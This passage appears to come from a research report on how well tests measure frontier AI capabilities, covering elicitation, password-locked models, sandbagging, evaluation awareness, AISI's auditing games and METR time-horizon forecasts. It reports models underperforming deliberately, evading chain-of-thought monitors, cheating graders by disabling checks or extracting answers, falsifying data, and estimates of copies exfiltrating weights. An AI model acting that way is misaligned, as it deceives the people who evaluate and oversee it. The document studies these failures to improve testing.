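The two largest gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the limits were already high. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the limit was very low. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak.

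Models also differ in how much they benefit from a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two models that gained almost nothing from budgets above 2.5 million tokens. One of them often used its whole budget without getting closer to a solution. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), removing a limit of $0.80 per attempt raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on a hacking benchmark by 18.8 points but GPT-5.5's by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 needed less than $0.80 for most of the challenges it could solve. A limit that is adequate for one model can therefore badly understate what another can do.

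*Beyond Success Rate* also tested agents on a defensive benchmark, where they had to investigate an attack. Spending more did not reliably improve their results. Finding the right records mattered more. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general pattern, but if this one holds, cheaper computation would help a spreading AI system more than it would help the defenders trying to remove it.

According to Costa, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has held test conditions constant by using a fixed harness and token budgets weighted by type of token. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but tests with a fixed budget can still miss what a model would do with a larger one.

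### Steps, retries and copies

Small changes in reliability have large effects on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^20. This is about 12% when p is 90% and about 67% when p is 98%. A tool that prevented four out of five errors would raise an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 98%, making it more than five times as likely to finish the task.

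Repeated attempts add to the effect. An agent with 90% reliability per step has a 12.2% chance of completing a 20-step task. By the formula behind AISI's pass@10 scores, it would complete the task at least once in ten independent attempts about 73% of the time. Retrying helps more if the agent can notice a failed step and repeat only that step. Two tries at each step raise the success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps to 82%. Two attempts at the whole task would raise that chance to only 23%.

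This may be why some models do better with one long attempt and others with several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long attempt with ten short attempts that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of separate questions. On FrontierMath it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short attempts. A tester who gives a capable agent many short attempts could miss what it can do in a single long attempt.

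The formula for retries assumes that failures are independent, but often they are not. A model that always solves 12% of tasks and never solves the rest also averages 12%, but ten attempts at each task would not raise its score. Detecting this requires success rates for individual tasks, not just an overall average.

A test with no successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all of n independent trials, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

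1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A developer who saw a model fail 47 times in a row could not rule out that it succeeds in about 6% of attempts, or one in 16.

This uncertainty matters more when many copies will run. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting its weights out of a secure network. It would fail all 47 trials about 95% of the time. But if 5,000 copies each tried once, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%. For some steps, one success is enough, since a single escaped set of weights can supply every later copy. Real copies would share many of the same weaknesses, and early failures would probably alert the defenders, so the true probability could be much lower. Copies that worked together could also do things that no number of separate attempts would achieve.

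### Failures that do not show inability

Some models fail a test because they refuse to do it. If a model refuses half of its runs and succeeds in 80% of the others, a tester who counts refusals as failures will report a 40% success rate. Palisade Research avoided this in its replication experiments by excluding refusals, but that works only if the model attempts enough runs to measure its ability.

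Refusals also offer little protection once someone else controls the model's weights. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a little further training undid a model's safety training. It also cites growing evidence that many techniques meant to remove dangerous abilities only hide them, so users can often recover them with a cleverly worded prompt. Testers who want to know what an open-weight model could do therefore need to remove its refusals first.

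Unrealistic environments cause other failures. In RepliBench, some models stopped after detecting that they were in a simulation. A simulation may also lack real-world opportunities, such as a careless administrator or a stranger willing to help for money, so the agent cannot use them during the test.

Tests can also be too easy to measure a strong model. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cybersecurity tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The tasks were too short to show where the models' reliability would begin to fall.

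### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden ability they already knew, so they could tell when a method had failed to reveal it. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

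The main tool in these experiments was fine-tuning, a short period of further training. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

| What the testers had | Result without the password |
|---|---|
| High-quality examples of code or maths solutions | Nearly full recovery; a single example was often enough for most of it |
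| A few hundred correct multiple-choice answers | Recovery of most of the ability |
| High-quality explanations of errors in code | Large improvement, but well short of the target |
| Solutions from a weaker model | Better performance than the weaker model, but often far below the target, however many examples they used |
| No good examples, but a way to mark answers | Recovery of most of the ability on the two coding tasks, but poor results in maths |

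Good examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject that had not been locked did not work well.

Where Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whichever of its own attempts succeed. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. The method failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer, as happened in maths, because there were then very few successes to train on.

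The failures matter more for prepotence than the successes, because nobody has good examples of superhuman abilities. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but it needs a reliable way to recognise success. Testers could check automatically whether a new copy works when they test self-replication, but they have no comparable check for influence over nations.

In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on examples from a weaker one often left much of its hidden ability undiscovered. They note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities this way, using examples from an earlier Claude model. A low score from such a test is therefore less reassuring.

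How an ability was hidden also affects how hard it is to recover. On a small artificial task, models that learned the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later, though all of them eventually did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock that changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers when the password is absent, which the researchers expected to resist elicitation better. They also note that prefilling, where the tester writes the start of the model's response, partly restores a hidden ability without any examples or training.

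Abilities that researchers lock on purpose may be poor substitutes for abilities that stay hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do the task well and then locked the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. These experiments also cover only abilities that the right prompt could bring out. They do not measure gains from new tools or a better harness, which accounted for the whole difference in Astra's case.

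### Ways that tests overstate ability

Test scores can also be too high. Testers sometimes give a model help that it would not have outside the test, such as telling it whether each answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points to the success rate when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an agent attacking a computer usually finds out whether the attack worked, but it is much less realistic for a scientific question that nobody has answered.

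Their scoring was also generous, because it counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. A system gets little practical benefit from producing a correct answer if it cannot tell which of its answers is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

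Cheating by agents is another source of error. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used a language model to search the records of CAISI's own tests in late 2025, and checked the successful cases by hand. Agents sometimes found the solution to a task, for instance in an online account of the same hacking challenge. They also sometimes satisfied the automatic marker without doing what the testers intended, for example by switching off a check in a program instead of fixing the fault.

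CAISI found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. On the 498 software repair tasks it examined from SWE-bench Verified, the worst case was OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed five tasks with code that would not have solved the real problem, inflating its score by about one percentage point. The loopholes were more serious on CVE-Bench, where several models passed certain tasks without using the software flaw the test targeted. CAISI's search may have missed some cases.

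An unintended solution can still reveal a real ability. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a specific flaw to make a server unresponsive. It instead sent the server an endless stream of random data, which had the same effect, so the score was wrong only as a measure of skill with that flaw. Testers looking for a route to prepotence need to ask whether the same shortcut would be available outside the laboratory. Overloading a poorly protected server might work there, but copying a published answer would not help a system with a problem that nobody has solved.

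Simplified test settings probably inflate scores more than cheating does. Palisade's replication experiments, for example, used undefended targets with planted weaknesses. This inflation compounds over a long task, as gains in reliability do. If an agent succeeds at 98% of steps in a simplified laboratory but only 90% in a real network, it will complete a 20-step task 67% of the time in the laboratory and 12% of the time in the real network.

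### Which error is larger in long sequences

Tests probably understate an agent's ability more than they overstate it on long tasks done entirely on computers, as long as the agent can check its work and failed attempts have minor consequences. Much of the work in copying a model or doing AI research is of this kind. The measured gaps are large, and they grow with the length of the task. A bigger token budget raised AISI's estimated time horizon about sevenfold, and a change of harness added 37 points to Astra's score. By comparison, the cheating that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified added about one point. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a test with a fixed budget can become less accurate with each generation.

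Test scores may instead overstate a system's real ability when people are working against it and one mistake can expose it. An agent caught on its first attempt does not benefit from the ten attempts that would have raised its chances of success from 12% to 73%. Defenders would also lower its success rate at each step, but the published experiments give little idea of how much, because few included anyone trying to stop the agent. The same uncertainty applies to influencing governments, where feedback may take months and a failed attempt could make officials more suspicious.

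A system may be able to turn some tasks of the second kind into the first kind by rehearsing. Many organisations run the same widely available software, so an agent could install it on its own machine, practise an attack there until it worked, and then launch the attack once against the real target. Evaluators sometimes give agents a copy of the target's code for this purpose, as CAISI did in some of its hacking tests. An agent with a small token budget would have to stop rehearsing early, so a test of its single real attempt would understate the danger, even if the test included skilled defenders.

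## Experiments on models that hide what they can do

A weak harness or a small token budget can lower a model's score by accident. A more systematic cause is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, either because someone told or trained it to or because a low score serves an objective it is pursuing. More tokens and better tools may not raise a sandbagging model's score.

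### Instructed, strategic and test-dependent underperformance

In instructed sandbagging, a person causes the model to score low. A developer who wanted to avoid restrictions might train a model to fail tests of dangerous abilities, or tell it to fail them in the prompt. In strategic sandbagging, the model answers badly without being asked to, because it reasons that a high score would hinder its objective. An objective here means only a result that the model reliably steers toward, whether or not it has desires.

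A model can also behave differently in tests without planning to hide an ability. One cause is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This can lower a score, as it did for some models in RepliBench, or raise one, for instance if the model looks for ways to cheat.

These causes can all produce the same low score, but they need different remedies. If a model scores low because it reacts to artificial environments, a more realistic one may fix the problem, but it would not help with a model trained to fail every hacking task, real or simulated.

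### How training could favour each

Developers might accidentally train a model to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* mentions two possible causes: shallow techniques for removing a dangerous ability, which only hide it, and training against refusals. If training penalises only open refusals, the model may learn to do the task badly instead.

Training on long tasks rewards a model for planning around obstacles, which could lead to strategic sandbagging. If documents available to the model describe how developers restrict or retrain high-scoring systems, the model could deliberately score low to avoid this. Selection among versions of a model could make sandbagging more likely in the way Critch and Krueger predicted.

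Evaluation awareness can develop without training that targets it. Much of a modern model's training takes place in artificial environments with automatic graders, where attention to the grader is rewarded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that, during training aimed purely at capability, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded.

Sandbagging would probably cause the largest errors for the most capable systems. To sandbag convincingly, a model has to identify the questions that matter, know the consequences of a high score, and make mistakes that look natural. A weak model is likely to fail at one of these. Thresholds make the errors worse because a stronger model has to hide more of its ability to stay below them. Suppose a developer restricts any model that scores above 50%, and three models have true abilities of 40%, 60% and 90%. If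 the two stronger models both aim for 45%, the test understates their abilities by 15 and 45 points, and all three look about equally capable.

### Demonstrations of sandbagging

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time could selectively fail tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), they also found that a model, or the people running it, could control its scores more or less at will.

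Later in 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied in-context scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an objective it has picked up from the material it was given. Some models strategically underperformed. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes this underperformance as spontaneous, although it appeared in scenarios the researchers had built to make scheming worthwhile.

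Experimenters sometimes give the model nearly all of the reasoning for hiding what it can do. In *Propensities Please* (2026), a prompt tells the model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevent this, and that it should therefore covertly underperform. A note before the question adds that the model has already answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will trigger the removal of its ability to sabotage research. The experimenters compare the model's answers with and without the note. A lower score with the note shows that the model can carry out the plan, but is no evidence that it would have thought of the plan itself, because the prompt contains the objective, the threat and the solution.

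Subtler prompts can also lower scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test were enough, even in models that nobody had trained to deceive. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag and then produced correct code anyway. A tester who counted only stated intentions would therefore overestimate how far the score understated the models' ability.

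OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most worrying result for a current model. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform strategically, it did so, and monitors built specifically to detect sandbagging did not catch it. Such monitors rely heavily on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write much less.

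Astra could also do far more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. AISI's tests suggested that the tasks it could complete this way were roughly ten times longer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors.

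### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

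Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The results also depended heavily on the method. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model understated another's awareness by up to 0.08. The ratings should not have depended on which model had taken part in the real conversations, but this explained 11% of their variation.

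Asking a model whether it is being tested gives a rough upper limit on how often it notices tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer this question honestly, so a model could deliberately underperform on the measurement of evaluation awareness.

The other common measure counts how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing about it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues.

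Reported rates for 2026 models are mostly higher than for their predecessors. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for prior models. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.8 conflicts. According to thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic saw more of these remarks than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos, but its automated auditing tool, Petri, suggested there were fewer. Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong.

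More realistic tests seem to prompt fewer remarks about being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by several models. The difference probably comes partly from flaws in the simulation and partly from differences between the models. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

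A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI calls reasoning about graders or monitors "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" for cases where that reasoning appears to shape the behaviour the test was meant to measure. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test more directly whether recognising a test affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness changed how safely models behaved.

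Concealment is also easier to notice when models recognize tests imperfectly. In one of the experiments by Li and colleagues, models rated real coding sessions between 0.41 and 0.60 on average, on a scale where 1 means "test", so they mistook a lot of real work for evaluation. If a model can do 90% of a set of tasks but drops to 30% whenever it thinks it is being tested, and it flags 80% of tests and 40% of real jobs as tests, it will score 42% in tests and 66% in real use. Users would get noticeably better results than the tests predicted, though still worse than the model could deliver.

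That comparison works for programming or customer service, where developers see plenty of real use, but not for the abilities most relevant to prepotence. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a model to copy its weights onto a stranger's server, so a model could fail all such requests without working out which were tests.

### AISI's auditing games

Detection is hard to study with ordinary models because nobody knows their true ability. AISI, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, therefore had two teams of three or four people compete. The red team built five models, training some to underperform with the password locks described earlier and leaving the others harmless. The blue team wasn't told how the models were made, and had to report which were sandbagging and on which tasks. For comparison, it also had a small, weak model that it knew to be harmless.

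The blue team did fairly well in a trial game with simple models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms about the three harmless models.

For the final game, the red team trained its sandbaggers to imitate the output of a real, weaker model instead of making mistakes when told to. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each harmless model.

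| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

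Without training, the blue team caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but wrongly flagged all three harmless models. It was willing to deploy only Cedar, which was sandbagging on every test. It caught Oak partly by luck, because its strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. With training, it caught Cedar but missed Oak, and its false alarms fell from three to two.

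Five models and one blue team are too few to give reliable error rates. The scoring rule probably also led the blue team to give more extreme estimates than it believed. But the team already knew that some of the models might be sandbagging and had weeks of labour for only five models. A routine check before a release would have to be more accurate with less prior knowledge and less labour.

### Signs in a model's answers and reasoning

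Reading transcripts works when a model makes mistakes that no honest model would make, or writes about its plan. In the trial game, reading them exposed a sandbagger that had learned from instructions to underperform and sometimes made obviously deliberate errors. Cedar's transcripts showed no such signs. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar answered 8, then gave the correct answer, 11, once the researchers supplied the password. The small model that Cedar imitated also got the question wrong.

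Automated readers flagged harmless models as well as sandbagging ones. One classified the harmless Baobab as sandbagging, partly because its accuracy of 49.9% seemed too close to half. The blue team also distrusted Yew, a small model, because it performed like a small model.

Psychologists who assess people suspected of faking memory loss use a more objective sign, a score well below chance on a multiple-choice test. Someone who does not know the answers should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing produces a score of 12 or lower only about once in a thousand tests.

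*Below-Chance Blindness* applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, and found that they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports a related experiment in which Llama-3-8B chose the fifth or sixth option in 58% of its responses. This pattern is itself suspicious, and a tester can check for it by shuffling the options. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, would neither avoid correct answers nor favour certain positions.

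Changing the prompt worked no better. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models. Different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model's results were a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

### Adding noise

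In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed a method that does not require understanding what the model is doing. A tester adds small random changes to the model's weights and reruns the test. This noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability, and the score then rises.

AISI tried this after the game, when it knew the models' identities. It measured an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but a model that scores 40% without noise would rise to about 44% in the first case and 42% in the second, which is too small a difference to tell whether an individual model is sandbagging. Picking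 the best result from many noisy runs also tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance.

The effect was much stronger, with a ratio of around 2, in models that had only been prompted to sandbag. Noise therefore seems most useful when the underperformance is a fragile addition to normal behaviour. Thorough training might make a model's tendency to fail as robust as the ability it conceals, in which case the model would escape detection. Testing many noise levels on tasks that take an agent hours would also be expensive.

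### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes text. The blue team trained probes to distinguish the activity of models told to play an honest character from that of models told to play a dishonest one, then looked for the dishonest pattern during tests. Cedar's readings were high across many tasks and fell when researchers who knew the password supplied it. This was the best evidence available before training began, but the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it.

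The team had good reason to doubt the probes. Double negatives set them off in Baobab, a harmless model. Maple's readings looked high only because the team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied sample. The probes failed on Oak, whose readings were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not.

Probes can also look for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the most informative layer. Such a probe doesn't rely on the model answering questions honestly. But it shows only that the distinction exists inside the model, not that the model uses it to decide how well to perform.

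Probes need examples in which the model is known to be honest. If a model's internal activity looked deceptive during those examples too, its readings in a real test would not stand out. A developer could also train a model until its internal activity no longer set off the probe. AISI's rules barred the red team from doing this, although earlier research had shown it can work. Testers can make evasion harder by never using the probe in training, so the model has no chance to adapt to it.

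### Training on correct answers

Further training was the blue team's most effective tool. For each test, the team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by roughly the amount it had been holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but AISI did so afterwards, and training on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

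Oak's password, however, raised its score by only 13 points. Training had evidently improved Oak beyond the level its lock was hiding, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of deliberate underperformance. Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted model gained 10 on a reasoning test. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy a winning game.

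AISI therefore recommends that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they don't know whether the model was sandbagging. A tester who wants a realistic estimate of what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Detection still matters because a developer who found that a model was hiding an ability on its own initiative would have reason to distrust its other results too.

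The example must come from the right task. Training Cedar on one kind of problem restored its performance on most others, but Oak sandbagged selectively, and training it on reasoning problems did not improve its hacking. Training the two models to stop refusing requests did not restore their performance either. So a tester who overlooked the one subject on which a model underperformed would find nothing wrong.

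A model that sandbagged strategically might resist training in other ways. It could perform well on whatever looked like training and then go back to failing, or it could fail so consistently that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward, which is known as exploration hacking. Both would require the model to recognise training and keep to its strategy as its weights changed. AISI's password-locked models did not plan in this way, so the game did not test this kind of resistance.

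### Whether models sandbag unprompted

Sceptics can fairly object that in nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the models to underperform, trained them to, or wrote scenarios in which underperforming was the obvious choice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found more studies of strategic deception than of any other property it reviewed, but questioned whether these studies show goal-directed deception or patterns that artificial prompts bring out. It added that its sample probably favours striking positive results, because researchers pay less attention to studies that find nothing.

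The review also rates situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", partly because models may have memorised the relevant facts. This is compatible with the high scores for evaluation awareness if models recognise tests by their familiar formats without understanding much about their own circumstances. The distinction matters little to a tester, because a model that fails whenever it meets a familiar format will still get a misleading score. It matters more for strategic sandbagging, which requires some understanding of a score's consequences.

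Testers usually find little bad behaviour when they don't ask for it. AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Falsifying data is a kind of covert misconduct similar to sandbagging. Apollo was not much reassured by the low rates, because Astra often remarked that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

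Successful concealment leaves no record, which is the standard reply to the sceptics, but that alone would justify the same suspicion of every model whatever the evidence. A clean result should be more reassuring the more often the check would catch a model that is sandbagging. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and uses a check that never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 5% if the check catches half of all sandbaggers, but to about 1% if it catches nine in ten.

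Clumsy attempts at sandbagging are also likely to appear before perfect ones. A model beginning to sandbag strategically would probably write down its reasons or make odd mistakes, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* judges that current models would be unlikely to hide reliably without special training. Few such cases have been seen outside contrived scenarios, which is evidence that unprompted sandbagging is still rare. That evidence will weaken if later models write down less of their reasoning, as Astra already does, or if developers train away the visible attempts without removing the underlying tendency.

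Testers could look for unprompted sandbagging by briefly training an unmodified model on correct answers to dangerous tasks and to harmless tasks of similar difficulty, then comparing the gains. If the model improved by 3 points on the harmless tasks and 25 on the dangerous ones, something had been suppressing the dangerous ability in particular. Ordinary safety training could produce the same pattern, so testers would still have to find the cause, but they would know that the original score on the dangerous tasks was too low.

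## Forecasts from capability trends

Testing requires a trained model, but a forecast could warn of danger before a model is trained. If a measured ability has grown steadily from one model to the next, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when a future model will reach a given level. The forecaster must also know the level at which danger begins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

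### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, covering most of the tasks. The researchers ran each AI agent about eight times per task and recorded whether it succeeded.

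For each agent, they fitted a logistic curve. It gives the chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

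A forecast based on the 50% horizon could come too late for a harm that needs only one success in many attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is exactly five, β is about 0.86, and the same curve gives a 10% chance of success on tasks 13 times as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then complete about one in ten tasks that take a person 200 hours, assuming the curve holds that far.

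Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates in the same direction and so affects the slope less.

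### Faster doubling and too few hard tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but since 2024 it was only 89 days. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that March, so the 89-day figure needs some caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of about four months, calculated from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024.

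Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change of tasks. Costa compared seven models that METR measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. On that estimate, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months without any change in the models. The confidence interval for the 1.2 figure runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could be much smaller. Costa also found that METR produced 73% of the quantitative results in his sample, which leaves few independent measurements to check METR's trend against.

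METR can locate a model's 50% point only if its task set contains enough tasks that the model often fails. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

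| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of the three values robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to help judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but a tester who relies on the trend to interpret an unclear result is less likely to notice a model that departs from it.

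METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress on work that needs judgement is less clear. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The trend is therefore a poor guide to routes to prepotence that depend on judgement, such as gaining influence over governments.

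*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, suggests that human working time may not be the best measure of a task's difficulty, and treats the relationship between the two as hypothetical for tasks that take longer than a day. A 160-hour project might be ten times as hard as a 16-hour one, or it might mostly consist of more work of the same difficulty. In the second case, a model's time horizon could grow from 16 to 160 hours much sooner than the past trend implies.

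### How much notice a trend would give

Suppose, purely for illustration, that danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours and today's best model has a horizon of 16. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time left is

D × log₂(160/16)

A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, which gives about 13 months' notice if the model's time horizon doubles every four months. If tests understate the horizon by a factor of four, a model measured at 16 hours has a true horizon of 64 hours, and two of those doublings have already happened.

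| Doubling time | Apparent notice | Real notice with an undetected fourfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 23 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 89 days | 10 months | 4 months |

A fourfold gap is plausible, since a larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimated horizon for cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold. Going from the 40-hour working week reported in November to 160 hours would take two doublings, or about seven months at the reported rate, but with a fourfold gap the model would already have reached 160 hours.

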